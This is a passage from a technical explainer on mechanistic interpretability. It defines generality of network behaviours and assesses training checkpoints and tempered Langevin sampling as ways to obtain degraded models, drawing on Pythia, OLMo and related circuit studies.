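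Under a definition based on the network's internals, a behaviour is general if it relies on weight directions that many inputs share. Moving the weights along such a direction worsens many predictions at once, so the average loss rises steeply, meaning the curvature is high. According to one forum reader's summary, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* matches low-curvature directions mostly to verbatim memorisation and higher-curvature ones to shared mechanisms.

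A network may store a quotation with few weights dedicated to it. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Huang and colleagues that traced memorised text by exchanging activations between models. More than half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on components for general language modelling.

The last definition is transfer, meaning that a general behaviour also works on new *kinds* of input. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but the shortcuts that could imitate it would fail. Random strings would test copying in this way, and longer numbers would test addition. A puzzle could test the Paris fact by requiring it as an intermediate step. English word-pair statistics fail on Finnish text. Researchers still have to choose which changes a behaviour should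 survive, since adding three-digit numbers may be a fair test of an addition circuit or may require a different circuit.

### Where the definitions disagree

The entries in this table follow from the definitions and from how each behaviour could work. They are not measurements.

| Behaviour | Lowers loss on unseen text | Many inputs use it | Saves much loss for its description length | Rests on shared weight directions | Carries over to new kinds of input |
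|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair statistics | Yes | Yes | Common pairs yes, rare pairs no | Probably, for common pairs | No |
| Repeated quotation | Yes, if copies are in the test data | No | No | Partly: recall may use general components | No |
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear: the lookup may be shared, the fact is not | Yes, if the network can use the fact in reasoning |
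| Two-digit addition | Yes, slightly | No, in ordinary prose | A rule yes, a table of sums hardly | A rule probably, a table hardly | A rule perhaps, a table no |
| Copying a repeated pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only copying is general in every column. Many inputs use word pairs, but the statistics don't transfer. Few inputs need the fact about Paris, but the network can apply it in new settings. The name of a behaviour may not be enough to classify it. For example, a network that adds by a rule and one that looks up sums in a table give the same answers to every two-digit problem, so a researcher has to look at the mechanism or try other inputs to tell them apart.

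### General, simple, early and robust

Simplicity, early learning or resistance to noise can be a misleading stand-in for generality, as Vaintrob and Panickssery's modular-addition networks show. A memorised sum is simple, because it is one small entry, but it helps with only one input. The general method is more complex but helps with every input, of which there are 12,769 for the prime 113. The networks learned the memorised sums first and also lost them first under noise.

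In *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob explains this by saying that training adds the least complex circuits first, while tempered sampling removes the least efficient first. He calls this picture a cartoon and concedes that its account of training can't be literally true, since a large network that always added the simplest circuit next would memorise all its data and never find the general method.

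Language models don't fit a simple rule either. They learn word-pair statistics early, and these are both simple and widely used. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that an apparent preference for simple patterns is only a preference for frequent ones. Wen, Wu and colleagues, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, report that on a set of small tests, models jump suddenly between memorised patterns and more general methods throughout training. A late checkpoint can therefore rely on memorised patterns in a particular test.

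Robustness depends on the kind of noise and on how the network stores the behaviour. If a network had three redundant circuits for one quotation but only one circuit for copying, random damage might destroy the copying circuit and spare one of the quotation circuits. Tempered sampling should be more selective because it favours low loss, and a circuit that affects only 40 documents hardly changes the average loss. But even under tempered sampling, survival indicates that a behaviour is efficient, and the behaviour may not transfer.

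### Discrete skills, learned in order of use

If a network's abilities come in separate units, a shortage of capacity should remove some and leave others whole. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that they do. They call the units quanta: single pieces of knowledge or skills that a network either has learned or has not. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and an optimally trained network learns the most useful first. How often text calls for them follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps on a share of inputs

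$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If every quantum saves the same amount of loss each time it is used, a network with the first n quanta has a loss of

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where L_∞ is the loss with all quanta learned. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, a capacity limit acts as a cut-off. The network has the n most frequently used quanta and none of the rest. Under these assumptions, breadth of use and efficiency rank skills identically. If some skills need more parameters than others, the two rankings separate, and a small network does better to follow efficiency.

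Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on the six smallest of seven Pythia models. Taken at face value, this gives a network with a tenth of the quanta only 10^0.083, or 1.21, times as much avoidable loss (L_n − L_∞). A degraded model could then lack 90% of the target's skills, all of them rare, and have only moderately higher loss. Even slight degradation could therefore remove a real but rarely used circuit.

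The prediction concerns networks trained as well as their capacity allows, and it applies most directly to small networks trained from scratch. Deleting weights from a trained network is not guaranteed to remove the rarest skills first.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built a task out of 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least common. Networks solved each subtask only above a fairly sharp size threshold, although the average loss fell smoothly as size increased. The results were noisier when network size varied than when the amount of data did, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

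The evidence from language is weaker. For most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than in one step. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by assuming that most predictions draw on several quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those whose loss would be affected by the same weight changes. Many groups shared a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the hypothesis but hardly a strict test of it. If the exponent were −1.24 in the calculation above, losing 90% of the quanta would raise the avoidable loss by 74%, not 21%.

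Later work gives the hypothesis mixed support. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which smooth loss curves hid sudden gains in particular skills, which became visible when the researchers separated the loss by type of example. The jumps that Wen and colleagues found fit less well with the idea that a network simply accumulates skills, since a network can apparently stop using a general method it has learned. Skills also depend on one another. Vaintrob describes learning problems in which a network learns a complicated pattern much more slowly if it hasn't first learned a simpler part of it, even though frequency and complexity are the same in both cases. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* offers a compromise theory that combines discrete subtasks with the gradual approximation of smooth functions.

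### There may be no single most general network

One commenter on *Dmitry's Koan* objected that "maximally general" doesn't pick out a unique degraded model. At the same loss, one network might have some very general circuits and some memorised ones, while another has only moderately general ones. Suppose copying repeated patterns lowers the first network's loss by 0.40 nats and reciting thousands of quotations lowers it by another 0.10, while the second network has fifty moderately common skills that each lower its loss by 0.01, for the same total of 0.50. The first network has both the most general behaviour and the least general ones, so ranking behaviours by generality doesn't determine which network is more general.

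One way to decide which network is more general is to compare their efficiency. Vaintrob describes tempered sampling as aiming for the best compression of the target that still reaches the chosen loss, so the more general network would be the one with the lower total complexity. The first network probably loses this comparison if its quotations take up a lot of space. But compression need not preserve the most efficient circuit. Suppose there is room for 10 units of complexity. Circuit A takes 6 units and reduces the loss by 7, while B and C each take 5 and reduce it by 5.5. A reduces the loss most per unit of complexity, but it leaves too little room for B or C. Together, B and C reduce the loss by 11, so the best network omits A. This matters less when every circuit is small compared with the total, but researchers often want to test large, important circuits.

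Different ways of limiting a network also favour different kinds of generality. Another commenter suggested that a network short of parameters would model the most important parts of its data and neglect rare topics, whereas one short of data would model everything coarsely and miss exceptions. At equal loss, the first might handle common French phrases well but no Finnish, while the second might handle a little of both. The random seed can also matter, even when the limit is the same. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which networks close to the threshold of a new ability fell into separate groups, depending on the seed, that generalised differently and used different internal mechanisms. A circuit's absence from one degraded model is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is narrow.

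## Intermediate training checkpoints

When a developer has published a model's training checkpoints, they are the easiest degraded models to obtain. They form a series from random weights to the finished network, and neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar weights. Vaintrob doubts that they suit his purpose, arguing in *Dmitry’s Koan* that models often learn less general behaviours first and generalise only later. Going back to an early checkpoint would then discard general mechanisms and keep narrow ones, the opposite of what he wants from a degradation.

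In the comments on the post, he is more favourable to checkpoints. He calls them a reasonable option because they remove effects that are hard to learn, and says researchers would ideally repeat an experiment under several kinds of degradation. An early checkpoint contains whatever the network learns easily, so its value for an experiment depends on whether that includes the mechanism under study and excludes others that might interfere.

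### Simple statistics come first

An image classifier can partly distinguish photographs of ships from photographs of frogs by the mean value of each pixel, because photographs of ships tend to have more blue. The covariance, which measures how strongly pairs of pixels vary together, helps further. Edges and shapes involve many pixels at once and show up only in higher-order statistics. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjecture that networks learn to use these statistics in order, starting with the mean, and call this the distributional simplicity bias.

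To test the conjecture, they used three imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest imitation was a set of random images that matched the mean and covariance of each class but had no other structure. Image-generating networks produced the other two, which were progressively more realistic. The researchers trained copies of one classifier from the same starting weights, either on the real photographs or on an imitation, and tested every copy on real photographs. For about 50 training steps, the copy trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the copy trained on real photographs. The copy trained on the second imitation kept pace for about 1,000 steps, and the copy trained on the most realistic one for about 2,000. During the first 50 steps, the classifier therefore gained nothing measurable from real photographs beyond the mean and covariance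 of each class. The imitations ranked in the same order in five architectures, and in a classifier pretrained on a different image collection.

For a single artificial neuron, Refinetti and colleagues derive the order mathematically. The neuron separates two classes with a weighted sum of its inputs. Early in training, its weights w point along the difference between the class means, μ₊ − μ₋. They then turn towards

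$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Suppose the classes differ by one unit in each of two uncorrelated measurements, but the first measurement has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The neuron begins by weighting both equally and later gives the second nine times as much weight, because it is more reliable. Higher-order statistics shift the weights again after that. The boundary between the neuron's two answers is a straight line at every stage, so the neuron uses more and more of the data without ever computing a more complex function.

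Equal accuracy on real photographs is indirect evidence of what a network responds to. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* therefore reverses the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training. One test makes the smallest edits that give photographs of one class, such as aeroplanes, the mean and covariance of another, such as trucks. A network that relies on shapes should still classify the edited images as aeroplanes, and should label them as trucks less often than the 10% expected from guessing. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one type of network assigned the edited images to the second class more than 40% of the time.

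Another test uses images that have the right low-order statistics for a class but are otherwise as random as possible. Early in training, networks classified these images well above chance. On some datasets, certain networks were even more accurate on images with independently drawn pixels than on real images. Accuracy on the synthetic images later fell, often to below 10%. The loss on them therefore falls and then rises over training. The effect was weak for handwritten digits, probably because the mean and covariance alone are enough to produce a recognisable digit.

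### Abilities that disappear

The rising half of the U is a problem for anyone using checkpoints as degraded models, because a checkpoint may have behaviours that the target lacks. For example, an early image classifier sorts artificial images by mean and covariance better than the finished one does. If researchers find the mechanism behind this at step 1,000, the target may no longer use it.

The evidence from language models is less clear. The same paper tested Pythia models on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs (bigrams). The loss on this text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. On text generated from the frequencies of three- or four-token sequences, the loss never rose.

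The second fall seems to have a different cause from the first. Early models have the same loss at every position in a generated passage, which is consistent with their using fixed frequencies learned in training. In later models, the loss is lower at later positions, which suggests that they infer the frequencies from the passage itself. This evidence is only correlational, but if the explanation is right, an early and a late checkpoint can do equally well on the same text by different means, and comparing their losses would not reveal the difference.

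A behaviour can also vanish from a network's output while the weights behind it remain. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, froze the weights of trained language models and searched for a small subset M that predicts bigrams when all other weights are zero. Leaving aside the weights that convert tokens to and from activations, the search minimised

$$\text{cross-entropy}(\text{bigram predictions}, \text{predictions using only } M) + \lambda \cdot (\text{share of weights in } M)$$

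where a larger λ produces a smaller subset. To measure success, Chang and Bergen compared the loss on each token under the subset with the loss under a true bigram model. In the finished Pythia model with 1 billion weights, a subset of 0.17% of the weights reached a correlation of 0.959. The correlation for the whole model was only 0.632, so the finished model as a whole has moved well away from bigram predictions.

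Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints. Subsets of 500,000 weights matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, with a correlation of 0.949. This was more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. By the last step, 143,000, the correlation had fallen to 0.919, and matching bigrams as well as before required more weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses the weights for subtler predictions.

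The search may create some of the bigram subsets it finds, since it also found them in models with random weights, although the match was weaker. In fully trained models, setting the subset's weights to zero makes the model repeat a single frequent token, while removing a random subset of the same size hardly changes the loss. This is better evidence that the models depend on these weights, but it doesn't show that the weights still compute bigrams when the rest of the network is running.

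An early checkpoint that behaves differently from the target may still share mechanisms with it. Researchers who find a circuit in the checkpoint should ablate the same components in the target to see whether they have a similar effect. For image classifiers, accuracy below chance on artificial images shows that the old behaviour is gone, but does not show what happened to the old circuits.

### When memorisation comes first

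Pixel means and word pairs are crude, but they summarise thousands of examples. Vaintrob's objection applies more strongly to networks that begin by storing individual examples. Whether a network starts this way or with general patterns depends on the task.

Addition modulo a prime is the standard example of a model memorising before it generalises. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113. It soon answered the training sums correctly but failed on the others until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, when its performance on them improved sharply. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. The researchers had worked out the model's general method, which uses sines and cosines, so they could track it separately from memorisation. The method had been forming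 since about pass 1,400, but the memorised answers masked it. Performance on unseen sums improved as weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

Earlier checkpoints of this network contain more interference than the finished network. A checkpoint from pass 5,000 contains part of the general circuit along with many memorised sums, most of which the finished network has lost. Researchers who want to isolate the general method would do better to study the finished network. Varma and colleagues argue that memorisation comes first because memorising circuits form faster, and that weight decay eventually favours the general circuit because it is more efficient.

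When some of the training labels are wrong, however, an early checkpoint is more general than the finished network. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced some of the labels in image datasets with random ones. The networks' accuracy on unseen images peaked early, then declined as they memorised the wrong labels. Stopping early leaves out much of this memorised detail, as Vaintrob would want.

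The difference probably depends on whether a crude version of the general behaviour is already useful. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 photographs of cats, 1,000 of them with wrong labels spread evenly over nine other classes. Then 4,000 photographs push the network to associate cat-like features with "cat", and only about 111 push it towards any one wrong label. Even a rough version of the correct association improves thousands of predictions, whereas to fit a wrongly labelled photograph, the network has to find something peculiar to that photograph.

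Modular addition has no shortcut comparable to the average blueness of ship photographs, because neither number alone gives any information about the answer. If the first number is 40, every remainder from 0 to 112 is still equally likely until the second number is known. Each memorised sum lowers the training loss by itself, but the general method needs several parts that help mainly in combination.

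Repetition also affects how much a model memorises early. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on the same 3,800 or so sums thousands of times. A large language model usually sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorise a passage early unless many documents contain it. The word pairs it does learn early are widely used but don't transfer, so Vaintrob's objection applies to language models mainly if "general" means transferable.

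### The same algorithm in different heads

Circuits like the one for indirect objects fall somewhere between word pairs and rare skills. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined how such circuits develop over the 154 published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Besides indirect object identification, they tested three tasks:

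- choosing a pronoun to match a name, such as "he" after a sentence about Paul
- completing a span of years, where "from the year 1732 to the year 17" needs a number above 32
- making a verb agree with its subject, so that "The keys on the cabinet" continues with "are" and not "is"

For every checkpoint and task, the researchers used an automated method to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the answer. They then searched for the smallest circuit, limited to 5% of the model's connections, that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when the other connections carried activations from a contrasting input.

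Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly, are generally not meaningful. The 80% threshold helps explain this. If a model prefers the right name by a logit difference of 3.0, its circuit has to reach 2.4. If the difference is only 0.05, a circuit needs just 0.04, which many unrelated sets of connections might produce by chance. The same threshold is therefore a much weaker test at early checkpoints.

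These circuits form early. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, appeared after about 2 billion training tokens at most model sizes. The heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Pythia models process 2.1 million tokens per step, so 8 billion tokens corresponds to about step 3,800, and 140 of the 154 checkpoints come later. Once a model had begun to learn a task, its performance on that task rarely declined, while its loss on general text kept falling for most of training. Degraded-model experiments can therefore use these later checkpoints to study a working circuit in a network that is worse at other things than the final model.

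The attention heads in a circuit still changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for predicting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function just as another head took it over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout, perhaps because other components compensated.

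To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues returned to the indirect-object task. They split the finished model's algorithm into three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others pass this on so that the repeated name gets less attention, and the last group raises the score of the right name or lowers that of the wrong one. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating its heads by the effect of ablating all heads that could have played the same part. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group. It remained stable when individual heads changed function.

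This is good evidence that an experiment on a late checkpoint can reveal the target's algorithm, but it covers only one task. The researchers also began measuring only once all the types of head were present, so their result provides little evidence about how the algorithm behaves while it is still incomplete, as it would be in a strongly degraded model. A score slightly above 50% is also consistent with other heads doing much of the same work.

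The algorithm was also similar across model sizes. The main types of head appeared in the indirect-object circuits of every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, although the 160-million-weight model lacked the heads that detect duplicate tokens directly. Larger models used more components for the same task, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size. The members of their circuits also tended to change less from checkpoint to checkpoint than those of the 70- and 160-million-weight models. A larger model is therefore a better choice for following particular heads through training.

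Beyond a certain size, larger models did not need less text to learn the tasks. On the indirect object task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. A checkpoint's token count is therefore a better guide than model size to whether it can do one of these simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which small models can't do at all, may allow a wider range of algorithms, and that the ability to do them may develop differently.

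### Heads that leave a circuit, or only seem to

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, three models with about 1 billion active weights each. OLMo and OLMoE are open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained on far more text than Pythia. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the token needed to continue a repeated pattern was at least 50 times its attention to a typical other token.

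In each model, the heads that met this criterion when the circuit first appeared overlapped with the final set by only about a third, as two sets of four heads would if they shared two. OLMo only gained heads, but the other models also lost some. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the typical attention to 3 and 1 times.

Xu then removed heads to see which ones still mattered. Three of Pythia's early induction heads had turned into attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Removing them when the circuit formed cut accuracy on an artificial induction task by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model had almost no effect. The OLMoE head that had fallen from 156 to 1 had instead switched to finding earlier occurrences of the current token, which is itself a step in continuing a repeated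 pattern. Removing it from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of only about 4 to 5%.

Researchers who relied on the attention pattern alone would therefore have dropped a head that was still part of the mechanism. They can avoid this error by ablating the same heads in the checkpoint and the target. Xu's evidence is limited because it comes from one training run per model and from sequences of random tokens. The low accuracy of the finished models also makes small effects uncertain.

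The study also found a large change that had little to do with induction. In OLMo, the share of heads acting as attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between the sampled checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. The induction circuit had already formed by 23 billion tokens. In Pythia, the same transition was gradual. Vaintrob's dial works best if nearby models have similar circuits, but OLMo's circuits differ across this jump. Removing random heads for comparison could therefore give very different results before and after the jump, even if the heads under study had not changed.

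### Other training runs

A single training run provides only one network at each step, and neighbouring checkpoints share most of their history. Seeing an effect in ten successive checkpoints is much weaker support than seeing it in ten independently degraded networks, because the same fragile circuit may have interfered in all ten checkpoints.

Further runs of the same model with different random seeds can help. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* used ten runs for each of three small Pythia sizes and five for the 410-million-weight size. The seed made very little difference to how the loss on generated text rose and fell. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints to the Pythia collection, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Training mostly went through the same phases at similar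 times, but a few runs were outliers.

Where a mechanism forms seems to be less reproducible than when it forms. Xu mentions that across six runs of a 51-million-weight model, different heads came to carry out the same behaviour. A checkpoint from another seed isn't strictly a degraded version of the target. It can still support the claim that models of this kind develop a certain algorithm by a certain point, but not a claim about head 6 in layer 4 of the target, because that head may do something else in the other run.

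### Learning rate and availability

Part of a checkpoint's extra loss may have nothing to do with missing skills. Training estimates the direction of improvement from a small batch of examples, so every step has some random error. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, determines how much of this error remains in the weights. In the simplest case, a single weight has a U-shaped loss curve and the estimated slope has random errors with variance σ². For a small learning rate η, the weight keeps moving around the minimum, and the average extra loss is

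$$\text{extra loss} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Suppose it is half its peak value midway and a tenth at the end. If the extra loss from noise is proportional to the learning rate, the midway checkpoint has five times as much of it as the finished model. Real networks are more complicated, but a higher learning rate still adds more loss from noise. Some of a 0.1-nat loss difference between two checkpoints may therefore come from noise rather than a difference in skill.

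A researcher with enough compute can briefly continue training a copy of the checkpoint while reducing the learning rate. The part of the loss that disappears quickly was probably due to noise, though some of the drop will come from the copy learning a little more.

The experimental settings used for a finished model may need to change for an early checkpoint. Xu had to run early Pythia checkpoints in 32-bit format because some attention values were too small for the 16-bit format that worked for the other two models.

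The larger obstacle is that few developers publish checkpoints. OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2, so Chang and Bergen studied its training using a replication with checkpoints saved during their earlier work with a colleague. Pythia has the most complete public series, with weights saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. The step 0 weights can also serve as a randomised control. But the Pythia models date from 2023 and were trained on only 300 billion tokens.

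The choice has improved somewhat since then. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because some of its checkpoints were missing. Two years later, Xu could study OLMo over 3 trillion tokens of training and OLMoE over 5 trillion. However, the earliest public checkpoints Xu found were at 2 billion tokens for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE. OLMoE already had induction heads by then, so researchers can use its checkpoints to study how its induction circuit changed but not how it formed.

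### Choosing a checkpoint

For Pythia, the findings above can be placed on a single timeline. The models differ in size, so the steps are approximate.

| Training step | Tokens seen | Share of training | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64–256 | 0.1–0.5 billion | Under 0.2% | Loss on text generated from token or pair frequencies reaches its early low |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.7% | Loss on that text peaks; induction heads appear |
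| 1,000–4,000 | 2–8 billion | 0.7–3% | Heads that copy the right name appear |
| 4,000 | 8 billion | 3% | Bigram subset is most compact in the 1-billion-weight model |
| 14,000 | 30 billion | 10% | One name-copying head in the 160-million-weight model stops copying |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% | Training ends |

A researcher studying indirect objects should therefore start no earlier than about step 4,000 and first check the model's performance on the task. If it is far below the target model's, an experiment may fail only because the circuit hasn't finished forming. Checkpoints between step 4,000 and the end of training offer many usable levels of degradation, though all are mild compared with what Vaintrob had in mind for crude interventions.

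The suspected interference must also develop after the mechanism under study. In an invented example, six heads seem to close brackets but also affect other text. If the model can match brackets by step 10,000 and the same heads take on an unrelated function at step 60,000, ablating them at step 20,000 should disrupt brackets and little else, making the bracket circuit easier to recognise. If the other function is predicting common word pairs, going back to step 20,000 won't help, because the model learned those pairs before it learned to match brackets.

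Checkpoints are a poor choice for deciding whether a behaviour is general or memorised, because the order in which a model learns behaviours depends on how easy each one is to learn. Models trained on modular addition memorise the training examples before they learn the general rule, whereas models trained on noisy labels learn the general pattern before they memorise the wrong labels. An effect that is present in an early checkpoint may therefore be there because it is easy to learn, not because it is general.

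Intermediate checkpoints are better suited to a claim about an algorithm, such as "the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it", than to a list of heads. To support such a claim, researchers should repeat the experiment at several checkpoints spread over training and report all the results. If a head seems to matter in a checkpoint, they should also ablate it in the target model and measure the effect.

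Vaintrob suggests combining checkpoints with tempered sampling. An early checkpoint would lack behaviours that are hard to learn, and the sampling would then remove behaviours that reduce loss only a little for their complexity. Ideally, only circuits that are both easy to learn and efficient would remain.

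## Sampling noisy weights around the trained network

Vaintrob's preferred method adds noise to the finished weights instead of going back to an earlier checkpoint. The noise is meant to preserve whatever the loss depends on most. *Dmitry’s Koan* calls this natural degradation. If the target model has a loss of 3.0 nats and the experimenter wants 3.1, the method picks at random from the enormous number of weight settings near the trained ones that have a loss of 3.1.

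A randomly chosen setting will probably have whatever most of these settings have in common. Suppose a circuit that stores one quotation works only if ten particular weights each lie within a certain tenth of their range. Only one setting in ten billion meets this condition. Few texts contain the quotation, so settings without the circuit have almost the same loss. A random draw will therefore almost certainly lack the circuit. A circuit for copying repeated patterns may need even more weights to be right, but settings without it have a much higher loss, so they are not among the candidates. Vaintrob therefore expects the method to keep general behaviours and lose memorised ones.

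### The distribution and the algorithm

In practice, researchers fix a temperature instead of an exact loss. Every weight setting w receives a probability density

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where L(w) is the average loss on n examples, w* stands for the trained weights, and β is the inverse temperature. Only the product nβ matters, not n and β separately, so the temperature can be written as t = 1/(nβ). At nβ = 10,000, a setting whose loss is 0.001 nats higher than another's is e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely because of its loss. The second term is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. It works like a spring, with strength γ, and keeps the samples from drifting off to an unrelated network that happens to have a low loss.

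No one can compute this distribution directly for a large network, but stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples from it. The algorithm starts at w* and repeatedly changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon)$$

- The first term is an ordinary training step. It moves the weights towards lower loss, using a gradient estimated from a random batch of m examples. A larger nβ makes this pull stronger.
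- The second term pulls the weights back towards their trained values.
- The last term, η, is random noise that has the same variance ε in every direction.
- The step size ε scales both pulls and the noise.

The noise alone would make the weights wander ever further from the trained weights. The two pulls grow with distance and eventually balance the noise. After that, the successive weight settings are roughly random draws from p(w). To get a degraded model, a researcher stops the run and uses the current weights.

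### How much noise each direction receives

The simplest case shows where the noise goes. Suppose that moving the weights a distance u in some direction raises the loss by hu²/2, where h is the curvature in that direction, and leave out the spring for the moment. The density is then proportional to exp(−nβhu²/2), which is a bell curve with variance

$$\text{Var}(u) = \frac{1}{n\beta h}$$

The average extra loss from this direction is h/2 times the variance, so

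$$\mathbb{E}[\text{extra loss}] = \frac{h}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n\beta h} = \frac{1}{2n\beta}$$

The curvature cancels, so every direction adds the same amount to the loss, but a flat direction has to move much further to do so. At nβ = 10,000, a direction with curvature 1 typically moves by 0.01, and one with curvature 0.0001 typically moves by 1. Both add 0.00005 nats. If the noise were the same size in both directions, nearly all the extra loss would come from the steep one, and the flat one would barely be disturbed. The main difference between tempered sampling and simply adding random noise is that tempered sampling scrambles the flat directions most, and those directions matter to few inputs.

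With the spring included, the variance becomes 1/(nβh + γ). The loss controls the noise only in directions where the curvature h exceeds γ/(nβ). In flatter directions, the spring mostly determines the variance, which is about 1/γ in all of them. If γ is too large or nβ too small, tempered sampling can therefore become ordinary random noise without the experimenter noticing.

### Setting the temperature with the local learning coefficient

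If a network had d directions of the kind just described, its average extra loss would be d/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives d/2, whatever the temperature. Real networks have many directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, or not at all. In a direction where it rises with the fourth power of the distance, for example, the average extra loss is 1/(4nβ), half as much. The same multiplication then gives a kind of effective parameter count, in which such directions count for less:

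$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big)$$

This is the usual estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced as a measure of complexity. The volume of weights near w* whose loss is within δ of the trained network's is roughly proportional to δ^λ for small δ, where λ is the LLC. Halving δ therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the weights takes about λ more bits. If the loss is quadratic in every direction, λ is d/2; otherwise it can be much smaller. *Math for AI safety* (2026) concludes that, in this theory, a simple solution is one with a small learning coefficient, not one with few parameters.

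Read the other way round, the formula gives a temperature for any desired rise in loss:

$$n\beta = \frac{\hat\lambda}{\text{desired rise in loss}}$$

For an LLC of 1,000 and a rise in loss of 0.1 nats, a first guess for nβ is 10,000. It is only a guess because the LLC estimate itself depends on the temperature. If the sampled networks' loss rises by only 0.08 nats on average, the estimate at this temperature is 800, and the next value to try is nβ = 8,000. The measured loss of the samples is what ultimately matters. Researchers can also use the LLC to report the level of complexity at which an effect disappears, alongside the loss.

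One reason for the dependence on temperature is the spring. A quadratic direction contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. With h = 1 and γ = 300, this is 97% of the full half at nβ = 10,000 but only 3% at nβ = 10. Another reason is that a sufficiently high temperature destroys whole circuits. A destroyed circuit adds the loss it used to save, multiplied by nβ, and this product has no fixed relation to the circuit's complexity. Vaintrob expects the estimate to be fairly stable as the temperature changes, but he also suggests measuring how much it differs between the very low temperatures common in the literature and the much higher ones he has in mind.

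### Which circuits survive

The LLC also makes it possible to calculate roughly when a circuit disappears. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the standard formula for how much probability a Bayesian learner assigns to the region around a solution. Keeping its two leading terms and replacing n with nβ for a tempered distribution, the probability is proportional to e^(−F), with

$$F \approx n\beta L + \lambda \ln(n\beta)$$

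The first term penalises loss and the second complexity. Now compare two versions of a network, one with a certain circuit and one without it. The circuit lowers the loss by s and raises the LLC by c. The odds in favour of the version with the circuit are

$$\exp\big(n\beta s - c\ln(n\beta)\big)$$

so the circuit tends to survive if

$$\frac{s}{c} > \frac{\ln(n\beta)}{n\beta}$$

At nβ = 10,000 the right-hand side is 9.21/10,000, or about 0.0009 nats per unit of complexity. A hypothetical circuit for copying repeated patterns saves 0.05 nats and adds 20 to the LLC. That is 0.0025 nats per unit, which is above the threshold. The exponent is 500 − 184 = 316, so practically every sample will contain the circuit. A second hypothetical circuit, which completes stock phrases from legal notices, saves 0.0001 nats and adds 5, or 0.00002 nats per unit. Its exponent is 1 − 46 = −45, so practically no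 sample will contain it.

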